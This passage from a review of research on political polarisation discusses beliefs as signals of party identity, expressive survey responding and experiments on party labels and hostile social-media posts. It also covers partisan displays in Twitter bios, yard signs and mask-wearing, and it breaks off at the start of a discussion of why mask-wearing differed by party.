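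Only some beliefs are suitable as signals of identity. They have to last, and people have to share and discuss them, which rules out most memories and everyday beliefs such as the best route home from work. It probably also matters how much a mistake harms the person who makes it. Being wrong about the route home wastes time every evening, whereas people who are wrong about the climate suffer almost nothing from their own error, because one person's vote and one household's emissions hardly change the outcome, and they even gain from the false belief if it pleases their friends.

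Funkhouser insists that such beliefs are real. They influence votes and moral judgements, and people probably can't sustain them without some connection to evidence, so they look for supporting arguments. This distinguishes Funkhouser's theory from Loury's, in which a professor who supports sanctions only in public would vote against them in a secret ballot. Someone who had come to believe in sanctions, as Funkhouser describes, would vote for them.

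In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, the philosopher Dan Williams develops the hypothesis that a belief outsiders find absurd may be an especially good signal of loyalty. A sensible belief is weak evidence of loyalty, because outsiders hold it too. Suppose a group contains 50 supporters of the president's party and 50 opponents. If the economy has obviously grown under the president, 48 supporters and 40 opponents might say so, and a listener could be only 55 per cent sure that any one of them supports the party. If 20 supporters and one opponent say that the president has never told a lie, the listener can be 95 per cent sure.

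Outsiders' ridicule could also keep lukewarm people away, as a shaved head does in the example of the congregation. But outsiders will laugh at anyone who professes the belief, sincere or not, so ridicule alone can explain why people would say absurd things but not why they would believe them. Williams needs a further claim, perhaps that sincere believers are more convincing or find it easier to keep professing the belief. An absurd belief also stops distinguishing the most committed members once the whole group professes it, so members who want to stand out would have to find a stranger one.

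### Shallow beliefs and trusted sources

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt that people really believe such things. Westra's *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* discusses George, a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory who told a television interviewer during Joe Biden's presidency that Donald Trump was still running the government. When the interviewer asked whether that meant Trump was to blame for what had happened in Afghanistan, George said no. Westra lists the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier among those who think an attitude like George's isn't an ordinary belief. On this view, it is closer to make-believe that expresses George's identity, and he doesn't draw the conclusions that a real belief would require.

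Westra is more interested in how other people react. If George admitted that Trump wasn't in charge, other believers might accuse him of disloyalty, but nobody would accuse him of anything for changing his mind about where he left a marble. Westra argues that people use the idea of belief both to predict what someone will do and to keep track of which community they belong to. Lawn signs that begin "In this house, we believe" clearly serve the second purpose, and they would sound oddly half-hearted with "think" in place of "believe".

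If Mercier and the others are right, absurd claims may be less dangerous than they sound. Someone who really thought a ring of politicians was abusing children nearby would presumably call the police or try to rescue the children. If most people who endorse the claim do neither, they may hold it only shallowly. But they may still shun anyone who denies it, so a shallow belief could divide people almost as much as a deep one.

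Neil Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, accepts that some people mistake their own imaginings for beliefs, but thinks this is less common than proponents of the idea suggest. A real belief can be so vague that it rarely affects behaviour. Many people who accept the theory of evolution see nothing wrong with a claim about viruses that contradicts it, because they know the theory only in outline. Failing to act on a belief is therefore weak evidence that a person doesn't hold it.

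Levy also points out that people can arrive at strange beliefs simply by listening to those they trust. A minority of real experts said that Covid vaccines were more dangerous than the disease. Suppose someone gives this claim a 1 per cent chance, and thinks a certain doctor would be 50 times as likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. After hearing the doctor, they should give it a 34 per cent chance. After hearing a second doctor they consider equally reliable and independent of the first, they should give it 96 per cent. Someone who trusts neither doctor stays at 1 per cent, so the two people can end up far apart although neither is trying to impress anybody.

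This is a serious objection to explaining partisan beliefs as signals, since Democrats and Republicans often trust different sources. But it doesn't account for every belief. Levy notes that hardly anyone with a claim to expertise said that the vaccines contained microchips, and that flat-Earth believers reject a consensus they could easily check. Whom people trust could also depend on their group membership. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to give people the same information from the same sources and vary only whether holding the belief wins them friends.

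### Paying for correct answers

Expressive responding means giving a survey answer that one doesn't believe but that shows support for one's side. Researchers have mostly measured it by asking factual questions on which the parties disagree and giving some participants a reason to be accurate. If the gap between the parties is smaller among those participants, part of the usual gap presumably isn't a difference in belief.

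John Bullock and colleagues (2015) compared participants with and without a financial incentive. Econlib (2013) quotes their conclusion that partisans' factual answers "should not be taken at face value". In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) ran a similar test on perceptions of the economy, which supporters of the president's party usually describe more favourably than opponents do. In two nationally representative surveys, they offered some participants money for correct answers and showed others an on-screen message about how important accuracy was to the researchers. According to Prior's summary in Washington Monthly, the money and the message each cut the differences between the parties by about half.

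Partisans can give answers that favour their party without lying, so we can't conclude that half the gap consisted of lies. Prior and colleagues think many partisans treat a question about economic conditions as a request for their opinion unless something motivates them to do otherwise. A Republican who says unemployment is up under a Democratic president may mean that the president is doing badly. The instructions for Prior and colleagues' 2004 survey, printed in an appendix, also encouraged people to guess on all 14 questions. Someone with no idea of the answer may well guess whatever suits their party.

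Political scientists widely recognise that people construct many survey answers on the spot, according to the review *Partisan Bias in Surveys*. Levy gives the example of the claim that Hillary Clinton gave uranium to Russia. Someone who has never heard it may ask themselves whether it sounds like something Clinton would do, and answer accordingly. They aren't lying, but they didn't hold the belief before taking the survey.

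Levy raises the further problem that people may earn the money by working out what the researcher thinks is true. Suppose unemployment has fallen under a Democratic president, and 60 of 100 Republicans say in an ordinary survey that it has risen. They could have four different reasons for saying so, and the effect of a one-dollar payment would depend on the reason.

| Why they say unemployment has risen | Number | Answer when a correct one pays a dollar |
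|---|---|---|
| They know it fell but want to support their side | 20 | It fell |
| They think it rose but know that official figures show a fall | 15 | It fell |
| They haven't thought about it | 10 | It fell, after some thought |
| They think it rose and expect the researcher to agree | 15 | It rose |

Payment reduces wrong answers by three quarters, from 60 to 15, although only a third of the original 60 were insincere. It makes the 15 people who distrust the official figures less sincere, because they now give an answer they think is false.

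In Prior and colleagues' surveys, an on-screen appeal for accuracy that offered no money had about the same effect as payment, so a wish to earn money by telling researchers what they want to hear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But such an appeal can also make people think harder, or suggest that the researchers want the official figure. Payments can also fail to reveal some insincere answers, if some people enjoy supporting their side more than they would enjoy a dollar.

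Even if partisans know the truth, they may not act on it. Econlib objected that real elections resemble the surveys without payment. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses nothing by ignoring inconvenient facts. Malka and Adelman address the same issue in *Expressive Survey Responding*, questioning whether evidence of insincere answers is good news for democracy. A Republican who knows that unemployment fell, but says it rose in order to support the party, may vote exactly like one who believes it rose.

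### Two photographs of a crowd

A better test would use a question so easy that nobody could get it wrong by mistake. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, based such a question on the dispute over whether Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration drew a larger crowd than Barack Obama's in 2009. According to IFLScience's *Trump Supporters And The Emperor's New Crowd Size*, they showed 1,388 Americans a photograph of each crowd, labelled only A and B, two to three days after Trump's inauguration. Obama's crowd almost filled the National Mall in Washington, while the picture of Trump's showed large empty spaces. Schaffner and Luks asked some participants which photograph contained more people.

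About 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the emptier photograph. Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* argues that only expressive responding could explain this, because anyone who looked at the photographs would have seen the answer had there been no political controversy. This is much stronger evidence of insincerity than the payment experiments provide, because respondents did not need to trust an official statistic or remember a fact, and had no offer of money that might have encouraged them to guess the expected answer.

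Some of the 15 per cent may have been joking or not paying attention. Levy mentions the blogger Scott Alexander's half-serious estimate that about 4 per cent of people will say yes if a survey asks whether lizardmen rule the world. Levy doubts that the figure is constant, but subtracting it here would still leave about 11 per cent of Trump voters. But only people who recognised the photographs could use the question to support Trump, so the rate of doing so among them must have been higher than the average for all Trump voters.

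Robert Ross and Levy repeated the study after a delay and published the results in 2023. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024), more Republicans than Democrats again chose the wrong photograph, but the effect was smaller. This could be because fewer people still recognised the pictures or cared about the dispute, though the original result may also have been somewhat too high.

The photograph question shows that some partisans will knowingly give a false answer, but not how many do so on other questions. People who would exaggerate a rise in unemployment may be too embarrassed to deny what is plainly visible. And where the truth is harder to see, more of those who give a wrong answer may believe it. Six in seven Trump voters didn't choose the emptier photograph, so most of them did not support Trump with an obvious falsehood, even in a bitter dispute.

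### Belief in a stolen election

Claims of fraud in the 2020 election matter more than claims about the size of a crowd, because someone who sincerely thinks the other party stole an election has a strong reason to distrust that party. Graham and Yair (2023) found that belief in the fraud claim was largely sincere, though some people thought it was probably true without fully accepting it.

They also found that confident believers tended to remain confident over time. This is unusual for political falsehoods, and it wasn't true of people who believed Trump's earlier claim that millions of illegal votes were cast in 2016. Stability is good evidence that people weren't making up their answers on the spot, but weaker evidence against deliberate expressive responding, because a loyal partisan could give the same insincere answer every time.

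Graham and Yair conclude that expressive responding "is not an all-or-nothing proposition". They cite several studies that found it and others that didn't, including work by the political scientist Adam Berinsky. These null results don't contradict the evidence from the photographs, because an incentive to be honest shouldn't change the answer of someone who thinks a rumour is true. Together, the tests suggest that expressive responding explains much of what partisans say about the economy and rather little of what they say about the 2020 election.

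Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, surveyed the same people eight times during and after the 2020 campaign. They asked whether the meaning of professed belief in falsehoods changes during a campaign, since people might profess more of them as election day approaches to rally their own side and sway others. According to CCPP's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, the main finding is that people do believe the falsehoods they report.

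### Signals that an anonymous survey may miss

In most of these surveys, only a researcher whom the participant will never meet sees the answers. Someone who professes a belief to impress friends has little reason to do so on an anonymous form. If the partisan gap stays the same when researchers offer money, people may be sincere, or they may already have stopped signalling because the survey was anonymous. Braghieri's students moved towards the popular view when they thought other students might see their answers, an effect that a purely anonymous survey would have missed.

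Researchers could combine the two approaches by varying both payment and audience. They might ask participants about unemployment and tell half of them that members of their own party will see their answers and meet them afterwards. Within each half, some participants would earn a dollar for a correct answer and the others would not. If partisans exaggerate to impress their own side, the gap between the parties' answers should be wider among participants who expect an audience. The dollar should also narrow the gap less in that group, because participants might lose approval by answering correctly.

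Even this design would only detect misreporting. If Funkhouser is right that people acquire sincere beliefs because those beliefs please their friends, neither privacy nor payment will make the beliefs disappear within a single survey. Testing that theory would require following people as they join new groups. Some universities assign roommates at random, so researchers could fairly compare similar students who end up living with Democrats or with Republicans. They could pay for accurate answers in private at the start and end of the year. Roommates also pass on information, so the survey should cover some facts that mark party loyalty and others that don't but that students discuss just as often. If private beliefs move towards the roommates' views on both kinds of fact, ordinary persuasion could explain it. If they move mainly on the facts that mark loyalty, the students have probably been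 learning which beliefs win approval.

Stated feelings are harder to test than stated beliefs about facts, because a researcher can't pay for the correct answer to a question about how warmly someone feels towards Democrats. The evidence on expressive responding therefore can't settle Fiorina's suspicion that people exaggerate their dislike of the other party in surveys. Researchers can get closer to an answer by observing how people treat someone who displays the other side's badge, especially when treating that person badly means giving something up.

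## Experiments on what displays do to those who see them

Few experiments require participants to give something up in order to treat an opponent badly. Most ask for guesses, forecasts or feelings, with little at stake for the participants. These experiments can still show whether displays affect observers at all, as long as researchers separate the display from what usually accompanies it. Suppose a Democrat reads an insulting post from a stranger whose profile shows an elephant, the Republican symbol. The Democrat may like Republicans less afterwards because of the elephant, because of the insult, or because any contact with the other side is unpleasant. Hiding the elephant would help only in the first case.

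### Boots, trucks and party labels

Observers first have to connect a display with a party. In *Do boots and a truck make candidates Republican?*, Grossmann (2026) interviews the political scientist Levi Allen about three studies of this step. In one, respondents chose between candidate profiles with about ten traits each, and it made almost no difference whether a candidate ate at the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A or did yoga. Overall, though, voters could work out a candidate's party from symbols such as cowboy boots and a truck, but they relied more on party and policies when they had that information.

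Sensible voters would use a candidate's clothes to guess the candidate's party only when they didn't already know it. Suppose 30 of 50 Republican candidates wear boots and 10 of 50 Democratic ones do. A voter who sees only the boots can be 75 per cent sure that the candidate is a Republican, but the boots add nothing to that guess once the voter has read "Democrat" beside the name.

Symbols can affect support for a candidate even when voters know the candidate's party. According to Grossmann, a Republican candidate who drinks Starbucks coffee and drives a Prius can lose support among Republicans without gaining any among Democrats. If that is typical, politicians have little reason to adopt the other side's tastes, which helps to keep those tastes partisan. *Cued by Culture* reports weaker effects. Respondents easily assigned a party to objects and activities that have nothing to do with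 politics. Seeing such an object in a candidate's photograph could change which party they thought the candidate belonged to, but it rarely changed their other impressions of the candidate.

Most acquaintances aren't labelled by party, so these cues probably matter more in private life than in elections. In the 2018 book *Frenemies*, Jaime Settle described how Facebook users see political meaning in ordinary posts, and concluded that using the site may increase polarisation. Experiments by Amber Hye-Yon Lee (2021) indicate that tastes with a partisan reputation can deter people from contact across party lines. To show that such a taste works as a party cue, a researcher has to rule out that people simply dislike the taste itself. For example, a Democrat might avoid a keen hunter out of opposition to hunting. If the Democrat is just as reluctant after learning that the hunter votes Democratic,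 the reluctance isn't due to party.

### A climate graph with and without party logos

Recognising someone's party may also make people less willing to learn from them. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) tested this in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* with 2,400 people from an online labour market, half liberals and half conservatives. Everyone saw a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and forecast how much ice there would be in 2025. The long-term trend was downward, but the latest observations showed a small recovery, which led some people to forecast an increase.

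Participants answered three times, with a minute for each answer, and earned up to $2.50 for accuracy. Some worked alone. The others were in networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, where each person saw the average answer of four neighbours before revising their own. Twelve networks showed only this average, 12 showed it with the logos of the two parties, and 12 showed it with each neighbour's ideology.

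The table shows how many people forecast a decline. Its final figures are the ones Sloane reports in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?*

| | First answer, all participants | Last answer, networks without labels | Gain among people who worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 61% | 88% | 3 points |
| Liberals | 74% | 86% | 5 points |

Without labels, the gap between the two sides disappeared. Conservatives seem to have needed liberals in their networks to close it, because only 71 per cent of those in five all-conservative networks ended with the correct trend. Liberals did about as well in all-liberal networks as in mixed ones.

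Centola says in Sloane's article that after the researchers added pictures of an elephant and a donkey, "all the social learning effects disappeared". This is true at most of the direction of people's forecasts, not of the size of their errors. The next table shows how far the average error fell between the first and last answers, in millions of square kilometres of ice.

| | Worked alone | No labels | Party logos | Neighbours' ideology |
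|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Liberals | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Conservatives' errors shrank by practically the same amount with labels as without them, and liberals' shrank most when they knew their neighbours' ideology. A single network in which errors grew pulls down the liberals' figure without labels, where the median was 0.35. Guilbeault and colleagues report that conservatives improved more than people working alone only in the networks without labels (p = 0.05, compared with 0.12 for either kind of label). But the difference between 0.57 and 0.56 in how much conservatives' errors shrank is no evidence that logos stop people from learning.

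Labels look more harmful among the conservatives who started with the wrong trend. Without labels, these people lowered their forecasts by 0.45 million square kilometres more than similar people who worked alone. With labels, they did not do detectably better than those who worked alone.

Timing also weakens the comparison. Over about a year, the researchers ran the networks without labels first, then those with ideologies, and finally those with logos. Within each period, they randomly assigned people to join a network or work alone, but they did not randomly assign people to a kind of network. Political news between the periods could therefore explain part of any difference between the kinds of network, although people's first answers were similar throughout.

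A further test with 677 people avoided this problem. Everyone saw the same four answers, two above the end of the graph and two below it, and a random half also saw "conservative" beside the high answers and "liberal" beside the low ones. Liberals improved with or without the labels. Conservatives improved detectably without them (p = 0.02) but not with them (p = 0.21). That is suggestive, but finding a detectable improvement in one group and not in another doesn't establish that the two groups differ.

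If the labels did discourage conservatives, the reason may have been trust rather than dislike. Conservatives who think other conservatives are better judges have a reason to discount the low answers once those answers are labelled "liberal". The logos didn't identify anyone, so any harm they did would have come from reminding people of politics, as in the 2026 experiment in which participants named an enemy, and not from signals between people.

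A later attempt to replicate the study failed, according to FORRT's *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The attempt was one of 26 by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. Only 54 per cent of the 26 studies replicated, and the new effects averaged 45 per cent of the original size. The failure leaves this much-cited experiment as weak evidence that party logos do damage, though it doesn't prove that they are harmless.

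Other research suggests that people can learn from an argument despite party cues. In a 2023 survey experiment, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that persuasive messages worked just as well when the leader of a participant's own party took the opposite position. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same result. The cues told participants the leader's position, not the party of the person making the argument, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict the climate study.

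### When partners know each other's party

Stronger evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which people had to work together. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation is Limited*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) asked 432 Democrats and Republicans to write notes adding context to misleading political posts, much as X users do in Community Notes. Each person wrote a note alone and then agreed on a joint version with a partner in an online chat. The researchers told some pairs, chosen at random, which party each partner supported.

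Experts then rated the notes from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. Joint notes scored an average of 0.76 points higher than individual ones when partners didn't know each other's party, but only 0.16 points higher when they did. The difference of 0.6 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.0. Separate panels of Democrats and Republicans also saw less improvement in the notes of pairs who knew each other's party.

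Who learned their partner's party was randomised, so this experiment isolates the label's effect much better than the climate networks do. Surprisingly, the label also reduced the improvement in pairs from the same party, so hostility to the outgroup can't be the whole explanation. Two Democrats who know they agree may see little need to question each other's draft, while a mixed pair may settle for a bland one to avoid a quarrel. Juncosa and colleagues coded the chats for disagreement, concessions and mentions of party and found no significant differences, so the chats don't show whether either happened. Pairs who knew each other's party added less text to their notes, but this accounted for only part of the effect.

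On posts from Republican accounts, mixed-party pairs improved their notes by 0.78 points, compared with 0.11 for all-Republican pairs. On posts from Democratic accounts, the make-up of the pair made no clear difference. Contact with an opponent and knowledge of the opponent's party can therefore have opposite effects, and a study that introduced both at once might show no effect.

The ratings measure how well people worked together, not how they felt about each other's party. Someone can write a worse note with a Republican without liking Republicans any less.

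### Anonymous conversations across party lines

Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, did measure feelings. In early 2020 they offered Democrats and Republicans money to test a new chat app, without mentioning politics. They paired each person who downloaded it with someone from the other party and asked the two to discuss immigration or gun control over a week. A comparison group wrote an essay on the same topics. All participants took a seemingly unrelated survey before and after, with 21 measures of how polarised their feelings and policy views were.

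The main analysis covers 1,419 people. Among those willing to complete at least ten exchanges, conversation reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations more than writing an essay did (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.41). The estimated effects on policy views and feelings were both in the same direction, but the one for feelings alone could be due to chance.

Combs and colleagues gave everyone who chatted a gender-neutral pseudonym, and the comparison group talked to nobody. The experiment therefore can't show whether anonymity helped, and conversations under real names might have worked just as well. Duke University's *How to Depolarize Political Toxicity on Social Media* (2023) mistakenly said that the research showed how "varying levels of anonymity" can shape political conversations. The versions of the app differed only in what they displayed about the partner's party. The table gives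 the reduction in polarisation for each version, in standard deviations.

| Partner's party, as displayed | Overall | 95% interval | Feelings only | Policy views only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other party (true) | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Nothing | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| The participant's own party (false) | 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The conversations without party labels had the smallest estimated effect, especially on feelings, though they should have had the largest if labels entrench people. Combs and colleagues caution that the groups are too small for precise comparisons. The estimated advantage of a true label over none is 0.10, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.4 if the two estimates are treated as independent, so the label may have helped, made no difference or done some harm.

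Showing a partner's party label might help because a pleasant conversation can improve a Democrat's opinion of Republicans only if the Democrat realises that the other person is one. Participants who saw no label could often have guessed their partner's party from what they said about guns or immigration, though not with certainty, so comparing them with participants who saw a label may understate the effect of knowing.

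The false label must have worked another way. A Democrat who believes they are talking to a fellow Democrat with conservative views on guns may conclude that Democrats disagree among themselves more than they had thought. This fits the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which disagreement from a participant's own party also narrowed the gap in warmth. In both experiments, displays that broke a stereotype reduced polarisation, so the effect of a label seems to depend on what people hear along with it.

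The overall effect of 0.22 combines the effects of contact, arguments and tone. People whose partners were more civil tended to become less polarised, but the researchers didn't assign civility at random, and participants who were already becoming less polarised may have made their partners more civil. The estimated effect was 0.38 for Republicans and 0.09 for Democrats, though this difference could be due to chance.

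The result is also less secure than it first seemed. FORRT's *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform* lists a 2025 reanalysis in which Lacko and Prošek reproduced the published numbers. But they also used Bayesian methods, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and the data favoured an effect for only two of the results.

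### Hostile posts on X

The people in these chats had agreed to talk to a stranger, whereas political displays on social media often reach people unasked, and many of them are insults. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how many hostile posts people saw on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered posts before they appeared on screen. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four.

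The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment (727 people) and added extra hostile posts in another (529 people). A control group in each experiment saw its usual feed. Participants rated people from the other party on a feeling thermometer before and after.

| Experiment | Hostile posts seen, compared with the control group | Change in warmth towards the other party, in degrees | 95% interval |
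|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.1 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The two experiments had opposite effects, as expected, which makes them more convincing together than either would be alone. About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports a shift of two points and no detectable difference between the parties.

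This experiment is the best evidence here that what people see from others changes how they feel about the other party, but the researchers varied hostility, not party labels. A post that calls Democrats traitors also shows which side its author is on, so moving it down the feed hides both the insult and the author's side. Other posts took its place, and some may have revealed their authors' politics just as clearly. Researchers could separate the two effects by hiding the author's party but leaving the insult, or by softening the insult but leaving the party visible.

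The extra posts matched participants' attitudes. Participants may therefore have come to feel less warmly towards their opponents because of what their allies wrote about those opponents. In that case, a display aimed at the ingroup can increase dislike of the outgroup even if nobody in the outgroup sees it.

Experiments that changed whose posts people saw, without selecting for hostility, have had mixed results. Piccardi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which seeing more from the other side reduced polarisation and another in which it increased polarisation. They also cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which found no sign that exposure to like-minded sources affected polarisation. A post's tone may well matter more than its author's party, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

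### How long the effects last

Tappin and Hewitt point out in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have shown that party cues influence people's opinions on policy, but researchers know little about how long that influence lasts. The experiments on networks, partners and feeds are also weak evidence on how long effects last.

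| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Logos or neighbours' ideology | Within the five-minute session |
| Juncosa and colleagues | Whether partners knew each other's party | The joint note |
| Combs and colleagues | Conversation or essay, and the party label | Several days after the chats |
| Piccardi and colleagues | The number of hostile posts | The day after the experiment ended |
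| Kim and colleagues | A chatbot's party and opinions | At least four weeks later |

Guilbeault and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't identify any lasting effect on participants' beliefs about climate change. In the experiment on X, anger and sadness rose and fell with the number of hostile posts while people were using the site, but the survey afterwards showed no significant change in either. Piccardi and colleagues describe the shift in warmth as equivalent in size to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. That rise has persisted, but nobody knows whether the shift in the experiment lasted a week.

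Even an effect that fades can sustain dislike if people keep seeing new displays. Suppose that hiding hostile posts for one week raises warmth by 2.1 degrees, and that a fixed share *r* of any gain survives each further week. If the posts stay hidden, the total gain approaches 2.1/(1 − *r*), which is 2.3 degrees if *r* is 0.1, 4.2 if it is 0.5 and 21 if it is 0.9. The rate of fading matters far more than whether the first week's effect is 2 degrees or 3.

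The chatbot experiment gives a hint of that rate, because nearly all its effects had gone after four weeks or more. If a tenth of a gain survived four weeks, *r* would be about 0.56, and permanently hiding hostile posts would raise warmth by about 4.8 degrees, or about a fifth of the fall in Americans' ratings of the other party between the late 1970s and 2016. On these assumptions, hostile posts on X would sustain some, but not most, of the dislike among the site's users. The gain would be larger if calmer users also wrote fewer hostile posts, and smaller if people with a calmer feed took more offence at the few insults they still saw.

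## Displays observed in daily life and online

If the effect of a hostile post fades within weeks, it matters how often people see new displays, and experiments can't measure that. Researchers have instead counted the displays people choose to make, in online profiles, in front yards and, during the pandemic, by wearing masks. These counts show how common displays are and whether they have increased along with hostility, but not whether either causes the other.

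### Political words in Twitter profiles

Twitter users can describe themselves in a public "bio" of up to 160 characters. Rogers and Jones (2021), in *Using Twitter Bios to Measure Changes in Self-Identity*, collected the bios of about 20 million users between 2015 and 2018. They found these users through a random 1 per cent sample of public tweets, keeping only those with an American time zone and English settings. They counted the users whose bio contained at least one of 13 explicit political words, such as "Republican" or "socialist", or one of 13 implicit terms, such as "feminist" or "MAGA". They used words about religion, sport and art as a comparison.

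| Users per 10,000 with at least one such word | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit political | 41 | 49 | 61 | 77 |
| Implicit political | 33 | 43 | 64 | 86 |
| Religion | 65 | 63 | 64 | 69 |
| Sport | 332 | 311 | 298 | 314 |
| Art | 339 | 351 | 361 | 372 |

Explicit political words in users' bios became 88 per cent more common in three years and overtook religious ones. Part of the rise came from new users, who were more political than old ones. But political words also spread among the about 3.5 million users who appeared in all four yearly samples, so some people must have added them to existing bios. Rogers and Jones also checked small samples for automated accounts and found no increase large enough to explain the trend.

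The implicit list probably exaggerates the growth. It includes "deplorable" and "nasty woman", which became political slogans only during the 2016 campaign. As Rogers and Jones acknowledge, someone who replaced Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" with "Nasty Woman" would count as newly political, although their bio was already political. Most of the explicit words are much older, so the growth in their use is more convincing.

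Even in 2018, fewer than 1 per cent of Twitter users had an explicit political word in their bio. Rogers and Jones conclude that the average American user is making politics a larger part of their identity, and expect this to deepen hostility between the parties. Their data show such a change in a small minority of people who tweet, and they didn't measure how those people felt about the other party. Hostility between the parties had been growing since the late 1970s, long before Twitter existed.

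Displays can also spread for reasons unrelated to polarisation. Tucker and Jones (2023), in *Pronoun Lists in Profile Bios Display Increased Prevalence*, found that listing pronouns became more common among American users between 2015 and 2022. Activists, universities and companies encouraged the practice. Jones and Cisternino (2024), in *LGBTQ Visibility Measured Consistently and Persistently in US Twitter Bios*, found that use of the rainbow flag emoji ratcheted up each June, during Pride Month.

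### Guessing party from the rest of a bio

People who don't mention politics may still give their party away. Essig and DellaPosta (2024), in *Partisan styles of self-presentation in U.S. Twitter bios*, started with a million bios from August 2019, of which 677,132 contained enough common words to analyse. Only 11,073 included an explicitly partisan term. (The paper gives this as 1.8 per cent of users, but its own counts make it 1.6 per cent.)

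Essig and DellaPosta deleted the partisan terms from these 11,073 bios and trained a program on 80 per cent of them to tell liberals from conservatives by the remaining words. It classified 74 per cent of the other bios correctly. Always guessing "liberal" would have been right about 56 per cent of the time, excluding the few users with equal numbers of liberal and conservative terms. "Christian", "patriot" and "husband" were among the most conservative words, and "music", "feminist" and "activist" among the most liberal.

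Some of these words, such as "feminist" and "activist", are hardly neutral, since they are on Rogers and Jones's list of political terms. The program was also trained only on people who announce their politics, who may fit the stereotypes better than others do. Nobody tested whether human readers notice the same patterns. A man who writes "husband" probably isn't trying to tell anyone how he votes, so for most users the word is at best a cue.

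Essig and DellaPosta suggest that bios could still promote polarisation because each user must show everyone the same one. In person, someone can mention church to one acquaintance and music to another. Phillips, Carley and Joseph (2024) propose in *Why do people think liberals drink lattes?* that how people present themselves on social media can shape which tastes others associate with each party. If so, a few openly partisan users could teach readers to see politics in the bios of many who never mention it.

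### Signs in front yards

Neighbours can see from a yard sign where a supporter lives. For their book *Politics on Display*, the political scientists Makse, Minkoff and Sokhey (2020) mapped signs in parts of Ohio and Colorado and surveyed the residents. The project covered 30,000 households over four elections, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The Upside of Yard Signs* (2020).

About one American in ten typically displays a sign for a presidential candidate, but signs can be far more common where people are keen on politics. *The Displaying of Yard Signs as a Form of Political Participation* (Makse and Sokhey, 2014) reports that in 2008 more than 2,700 of the 11,500 homes in Upper Arlington, a wealthy suburb of Columbus, had at least one political sign. Makse and Sokhey chose the suburb for its high level of participation, and well over 80 per cent of its voters turned out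 that year.

Men, white people, churchgoers, extroverts, people with high incomes, people with strong political views and households without children are the most likely to put up signs. A large part of their motive is to let others know where they stand. Makse and Sokhey also found that people whose neighbours had signs were more likely to cite a wish to communicate, relative to a wish to show pride. They didn't ask people without signs for their reasons, partly because many of them may never have thought of putting one up. It is therefore unclear how many people leave their lawns bare because they fear their neighbours.

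Makse and colleagues found little evidence of "sign wars", in which people put up signs to retaliate against their neighbours. Obama and McCain signs each tended to be near signs for the same candidate, even after the researchers accounted for how many supporters of each party lived nearby. They interpret this as solidarity, but it could also mean that people who disagree with the nearest signs keep quiet, as outnumbered campaign donors did, or that signs spread through local organisations. More than half of the Upper Arlington homes with an Obama sign had at least one from the same local progressive group.

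One in five people said that lawn signs made them anxious, a quarter that the signs made them angry and a third that the signs made them proud. Residents were more likely to feel anxious if the signs near them supported the other candidate. But people surrounded by the other side's signs usually live among its voters too, and might have felt uneasy even without the signs. A survey of the same residents before the signs went up would help to separate the effect of the signs from the effect of living among the other side's voters.

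Most people don't seem to shun a neighbour over a political sign. Even in 2016, two thirds said they would still interact with someone who displayed one for the opposing candidate. Signs also led to conversations, some of them productive. These findings are more encouraging than the figures on anger, but a substantial minority did not say they would interact, and what people tell a researcher may differ from what they do.

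### What a face mask revealed in 2020

Masks are harder to interpret as signals of identity, because people also wear them to avoid infection. In December 2020, Powdthavee, Riyanto and colleagues (2021), in *When face masks signal social identity*, asked 615 Americans what they would do in a hypothetical situation involving Covid-19, and classed them as mask wearers or non-wearers. Among Democrats, 98 per cent were wearers, compared with 88 per cent of independents and 84 per cent of Republicans. Republicans were about eight times as likely as Democrats to be non-wearers. Most people in both parties were wearers, so going without a mask was a much stronger indication of someone's party than wearing one.

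This gap could have several causes, and each implies something different about when it should shrink or grow.

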